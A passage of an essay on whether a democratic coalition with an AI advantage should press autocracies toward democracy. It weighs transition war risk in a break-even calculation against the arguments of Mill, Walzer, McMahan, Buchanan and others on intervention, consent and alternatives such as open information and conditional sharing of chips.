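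The value of *a* is 2.4 percent, the baseline in Mansfield and Snyder's 2002 model. The other values are assumptions: 1.2 percent for *c*, five years for *T* and 30 years for *H*. With these numbers, a lasting democracy avoids 0.36 wars, or about one war for every three countries that consolidate.

| Yearly risk during the transition | Where the figure comes from | Extra wars expected in five years | Chance of consolidation needed |
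|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | The 2002 model at a domestic concentration of 4 | 0.10 | 28% |
| 7.1% | The 2002 model at a concentration of 3 | 0.24 | 65% |
| 9.6% | Four times the baseline, Mansfield and Snyder's 2005 multiple | 0.36 | 100% |
| 11.3% | The 2002 model at a concentration of 2 | 0.45 | Out of reach |

A 28 percent chance of consolidation might be realistic, since about 39 percent of the autocracies that began to liberalize became democracies and fewer went on to consolidate. A 65 percent chance is well above the historical rate. At a risk of 11.3 percent, the coalition would cause more wars than it prevented even if it were certain to succeed.

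The higher figures are poor forecasts because they depend on so few wars. But the later research that found no clear effect on war could not rule out odds 2.6 times as high as normal. Those odds would mean a yearly risk of about 6 percent, and the coalition would then need a 50 percent chance of success.

For a major power like Russia or China, the model's yearly risks at a concentration of 4 are about 8 percent without a transition and 14 percent after an incomplete one. If consolidation halved the 8 percent, the required chance of success would be 25 percent, about the same as for Norvania. The stakes would be higher, though, because each transition would add 0.3 wars instead of 0.1.

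### How much more peaceful is a democracy?

The most doubtful number in the calculation is *c*. Halving the risk of war is a generous assumption, because the democratic peace covers only wars between democracies.

Quackenbush and Rudy (2006), in *Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace*, used data from 1816 to 2001 to test whether democracies are more peaceful toward all states. They examined how often states had militarized disputes, how often they started them and how many soldiers died in their wars. They found strong support for peace between democracies but little, if any, for a broader peacefulness. According to Democracy Action Lab, a 1989 study by Maoz and Abdolali likewise found that democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes, although their disputes were less likely to become wars.

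The gain appears small in Mansfield and Snyder's own data. In their main model, the odds of war were about 1.3 times as high for stable autocracies as for stable democracies, and the difference was not statistically significant. If that estimate is right, *c* is about 1.9 percent, and the coalition would need a success rate of about two-thirds even with the lowest transition risk in the table. If democracies are no more peaceful than autocracies, pressure that adds any risk cannot avert enough wars to offset it.

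The gain also depends on a country's likely opponents. Suppose that half of Norvania's risk of war comes from quarrels with democracies and that consolidation would remove that half. Its yearly risk would then fall to 1.2 percent, as the calculation assumes. If only a quarter came from such quarrels, the risk would fall only to 1.8 percent, and the required chance of success would double to 56 percent. By this reasoning, China might gain more than most countries, because its most dangerous disputes are with Taiwan, the United States, Japan and India, all of which hold competitive elections.

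Those countries would also have to believe that China had changed. According to Democracy Action Lab, John Owen argued in 1994 that liberal democracies keep the peace with states they perceive as liberal. He used this to explain apparent exceptions to the democratic peace, such as the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States. Taiwan's voters might take years to accept that a new Chinese democracy was genuine.

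### What the calculation leaves out

Failure may leave a country more dangerous than before, since a collapse into full autocracy is associated with more deadly disputes. If a new dictatorship in Norvania had a 3 percent yearly risk of war instead of 2.4 percent, the required chance of success at the lowest transition risk would rise from 28 to 52 percent.

The calculation also treats all wars as equal, so a border war that kills 1,000 soldiers counts as much as a nuclear war. If wars during a transition do twice as much harm on average as the wars the autocracy would otherwise fight, the coalition would need an 89 percent chance of success. If they do three times as much harm, no chance of success is high enough. For a nuclear-armed state, a small risk of a very large war could therefore matter more than the total number of wars.

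Other omissions weaken the case for pressure. Civil wars do not count, although they are probably the greater danger in a half-finished transition. Neither does a war that an autocracy starts in order to stop the coalition from gaining its lead. Some autocracies would have become democracies without pressure, in which case the coalition deserves less credit for the peace that follows.

However, a longer time horizon helps the case for pressure. If the comparison covers 60 years after the transition, the chance of success needs to be only 14 percent when the transition risk is 4.4 percent, and 62 percent when the risk is 11.3 percent. A supporter who expects democracy to last for generations can therefore accept a good deal of danger at the start. But the benefits depend on the democracy surviving longer than many have.

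### Must a people free itself?

A policy could reduce the number of wars and still wrong the people it is supposed to help. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), John Stuart Mill generally opposed using force to help a people overthrow its own rulers. He thought people learn to value and defend freedom by fighting for it. If they do not want it enough to defeat their domestic oppressors, he argued, freedom that others give them will have "nothing real, nothing permanent", and some general or group of conspirators will soon take it away.

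This is partly a prediction, and the record of foreign-imposed regime change mostly supports it. West Germany and Japan are important exceptions, and Mill himself would not say "never". His principle was also less universal than it sounds, because he denied that peoples he called "barbarians" had any right to national independence. He used that view, which nobody should revive, to excuse colonial rule.

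Mill allowed exceptions that supporters of an AI lead could use. A free country threatened by a coalition of despots could treat the popular party in each of their countries as its natural ally. A country that won a defensive war could refuse to make peace with a ruler who remained a permanent threat. A free country could also help a people whose tyrant relied on foreign troops. Mill thought Britain could rightly have opposed Russia's helping Austria to crush Hungary in 1849. By the same reasoning, a coalition could stop Russia from rescuing a dictator in Belarus without trying to change the government in Moscow.

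In *The Moral Standing of States*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1980) gave self-determination more weight than democracy. He distinguished a government's legitimacy at home from its legitimacy abroad. Citizens may rebel against a tyrant, but they may also decide that rebellion is too dangerous or that the government is tolerable. Walzer argued that foreigners know too little about the country to make this choice for them. Foreigners should presume that a people and its government fit each other in some way, and should not invade unless they obviously do not.

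Walzer allowed military intervention to support a people fighting for national liberation, to counter another state's intervention in a civil war, or to stop massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion. Ordinary oppression was not enough. His example was Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a first round of fighting against the Somoza dictatorship in 1978 and won the following summer. In between, they had to broaden their coalition and make commitments about the government they would create. Walzer thought a foreign rescue in 1978 would have cut this bargaining short. The case also bears on the risk of war, because a movement that has had to negotiate with its rivals may find it easier to share power with them later.

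Walzer also imagined that Sweden had a chemical that could turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats if someone added it to their water. It would cause no violence, and the Algerians would feel no loss. He was certain that Sweden should not use it, because the Algerians' own religion and politics have value for them that foreigners have no right to override.

A secret AI persuasion campaign would be a weaker version of the chemical in Walzer's thought experiment, because chatbots are far from being able to rewrite a culture and people can stop talking to them. But a foreign government that secretly used millions of chatbots to change a country's politics would still be making a choice that Walzer reserves for the country's citizens. An openly foreign service that answers questions is easier to defend, because its users know who runs it and can disagree.

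In *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1996) defines intervention as the use of coercion, compulsion or manipulation to change another state's policies or practices. He gives the example of planting agents who can dictate what its newspapers print. A covert AI campaign would clearly count as intervention. McMahan leaves open whether conditional aid is coercive, and Walzer did not mean to rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure. Their arguments therefore count much more against manipulation and force than against a coalition that shares technology only with its members.

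### The case for helping a revolution

According to *Revolution and Intervention*, most philosophers who write about the subject now reject Walzer's view that self-determination forbids humanitarian intervention against ordinary oppression. One of McMahan's reasons for rejecting it is that a government may represent only one part of the population, so respecting its independence does little for the rest. Another is that groups have no right to do whatever they like to their members. A parent may have some freedom to punish a child too harshly, but others may step in once the punishment passes a certain point. McMahan thinks a state can likewise pass that point through oppression that falls well short of massacre.

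He also doubts that the outcome of a civil struggle shows what a people wants. A government can collect taxes and control information, and a minority can have power out of proportion to its size. Bosnian Serbs, for instance, had access to weapons left by the Yugoslav territorial army. In such cases, helping the weaker side may bring the result closer to what the population would have chosen.

AI could make this objection to Walzer much stronger. He argued that soldiers and police officers come from families, neighborhoods and classes, so they will not fight for long unless the regime has some support in society. If a regime survives, foreigners therefore have some reason to think that part of the population accepts it. They would lose that reason if machines did the policing and fighting. Mill's test would fail too, because people might value freedom enough to die for it and still have no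 chance against a robotic army. Today's autocracies depend on people to enforce their orders, so this argument applies to future regimes.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan would allow foreigners to do more. In *Self-determination, revolution, and intervention* (2016), he rejects the idea that interveners must stop using force to shape the new political order once the old regime has fallen. If a revolution is about to produce another dictatorship, he reasons, the people will not be governing themselves anyway. Massimo Renzo explains that Buchanan would sometimes permit intervention without the rebelling population's consent. In *The Ethics of Revolution and Intervention in Revolution* (2025), Buchanan bases his account on the particular problems revolutionaries face and how they typically deal with them.

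Buchanan's view would permit a coalition to stay and keep a transition from stalling, which might reduce the danger of war. But the coalition would be judging whether other people's revolution was going well, and it would have an obvious stake in that judgment.

Michael Doyle's *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* (2009) takes a middle position. Doyle would allow more interventions than Walzer's three kinds, but wants better criteria for deciding when they are likely to do more good than harm. This requirement is sensible but hard to meet, as the break-even calculation shows. A coalition can know that a dictatorship is unjust and still have little idea whether its plan will make things better.

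### Who bears the risk?

The people who decide to press for democracy are seldom the ones who would die in a resulting war. At a yearly risk of 4.4 percent, Norvania would have about a 20 percent chance of at least one war during a five-year transition, compared with 11 percent if nothing changed. Norvanian conscripts and their neighbors would bear most of this extra risk, while many of the benefits would go to people who are now children.

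Consent can make such a risk easier to justify. Bowen argues in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* that interveners can appeal to the good of saving the intended beneficiaries if those people consent to the intervention, but not if they refuse it. Polls in a dictatorship are a poor guide to consent, but mass strikes or protests give better evidence. However, a protester in Norvania cannot consent for someone across the border. In the case of China, the people of Taiwan would face some of the greatest danger, and a coalition could at least ask their elected government before acting.

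Helping rebels or dissidents does not avoid the problem. Frowe argues in *Why We (Usually) Shouldn't Fund Rebellions* that a foreign state that funds rebels may contribute to unjust harm even if they are fighting a murderous government. Finlay argues in *Assisting Rebels Abroad* that such help also raises political complications that are less obvious when a state intervenes directly to protect people from an imminent threat. For example, the sponsor and the rebels may have different aims. A government that gave Norvanian dissidents an AI system for organizing strikes would share some responsibility if an armed faction used it to plan attacks.

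Many people also think it is worse to cause a war than to fail to prevent one. Someone who thought it was twice as bad would double the left side of the break-even condition, raising the required chance of success from 28 to 56 percent. A supporter of pressure can reply that leaving an autocracy alone also exposes people to risks they never chose, as with Ukrainians, who had no vote on whether Russia should be an autocracy.

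### The cost of leaving autocracies alone

A count of wars leaves out most of the harm that autocracies do, such as China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people under a stable dictatorship. The break-even calculation also leaves out torture, censorship and imprisonment without a fair trial. Someone could therefore support pressing for democracy while accepting that it would cause slightly more war, just as many people support uprisings that they know will get people killed.

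The argument for pressing for democracy becomes much stronger if AI could make a dictatorship permanent. In the past, foreigners who waited could expect a dictator to die, lose the army's loyalty or make a fatal mistake. If AI removed those chances, waiting would mean giving up on the country's freedom for good. It would then be appropriate to compare the options over a longer period. Over the 100 years after the transition, even a transition risk of 11.3 percent would be worth taking if the chance of consolidation were above 37 percent.

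But a failed transition could also end in permanent dictatorship if a general seized control of an AI-run army during the confusion. Pressure for democracy might lead rulers to automate their police sooner. The possibility of permanent rule is therefore a better reason to prevent any government from acquiring such an army than to overthrow existing governments.

### The alternatives

Under traditional just war theory, as McMahan explains it, an intervention is wrong if a less destructive method has a comparable chance of success. Supporters of strong pressure must therefore show that it would work better than milder policies.

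Waiting avoids the added danger of a transition but leaves the danger of autocracy. At a yearly risk of 2.4 percent, Norvania would have a 57 percent chance of at least one war over 35 years. Waiting makes most sense if democracies use the time well, for instance by helping exiles build parties or planning how to secure weapons if the regime falls. It makes much less sense if AI is quickly eliminating the chance of change.

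Gradual liberalization reduces the danger only if it makes each year safer. If Norvania's transition took 15 years at a yearly risk of 4.4 percent, the required chance of success would rise to 83 percent, but it would be 25 percent if the slower pace cut the yearly risk to 3 percent. Carothers's small steps might make each year safer by giving politicians practice at losing, but only as long as the ruler allows those steps.

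Open information needs less cooperation from the ruler and is close to the moral support that Mill allowed free countries to give. It should respect people's choices if the service providing it is open about who runs it and does not try to manipulate them. But its effects are hard to predict. It might change very little, as the internet did in China and Russia, or bring down a government when nothing is ready to replace it.

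Sharing the benefits of AI without conditions is probably the safest policy, but also the least likely to change a regime. A new malaria vaccine would help people in Norvania whether or not their ruler held an election. But he could take credit for it and spend the money he saved on his police.

Unconditional sharing also gives up the kind of influence that the EU's conditions for membership had on Hungary and Romania. A coalition could give away medicines and farming technology while attaching conditions to advanced chips, which are much more useful for surveillance. The conditions could be limits on AI-powered repression, as in Amodei's 2026 proposal, instead of immediate elections, though an autocrat who accepted them would have a strong incentive to cheat.
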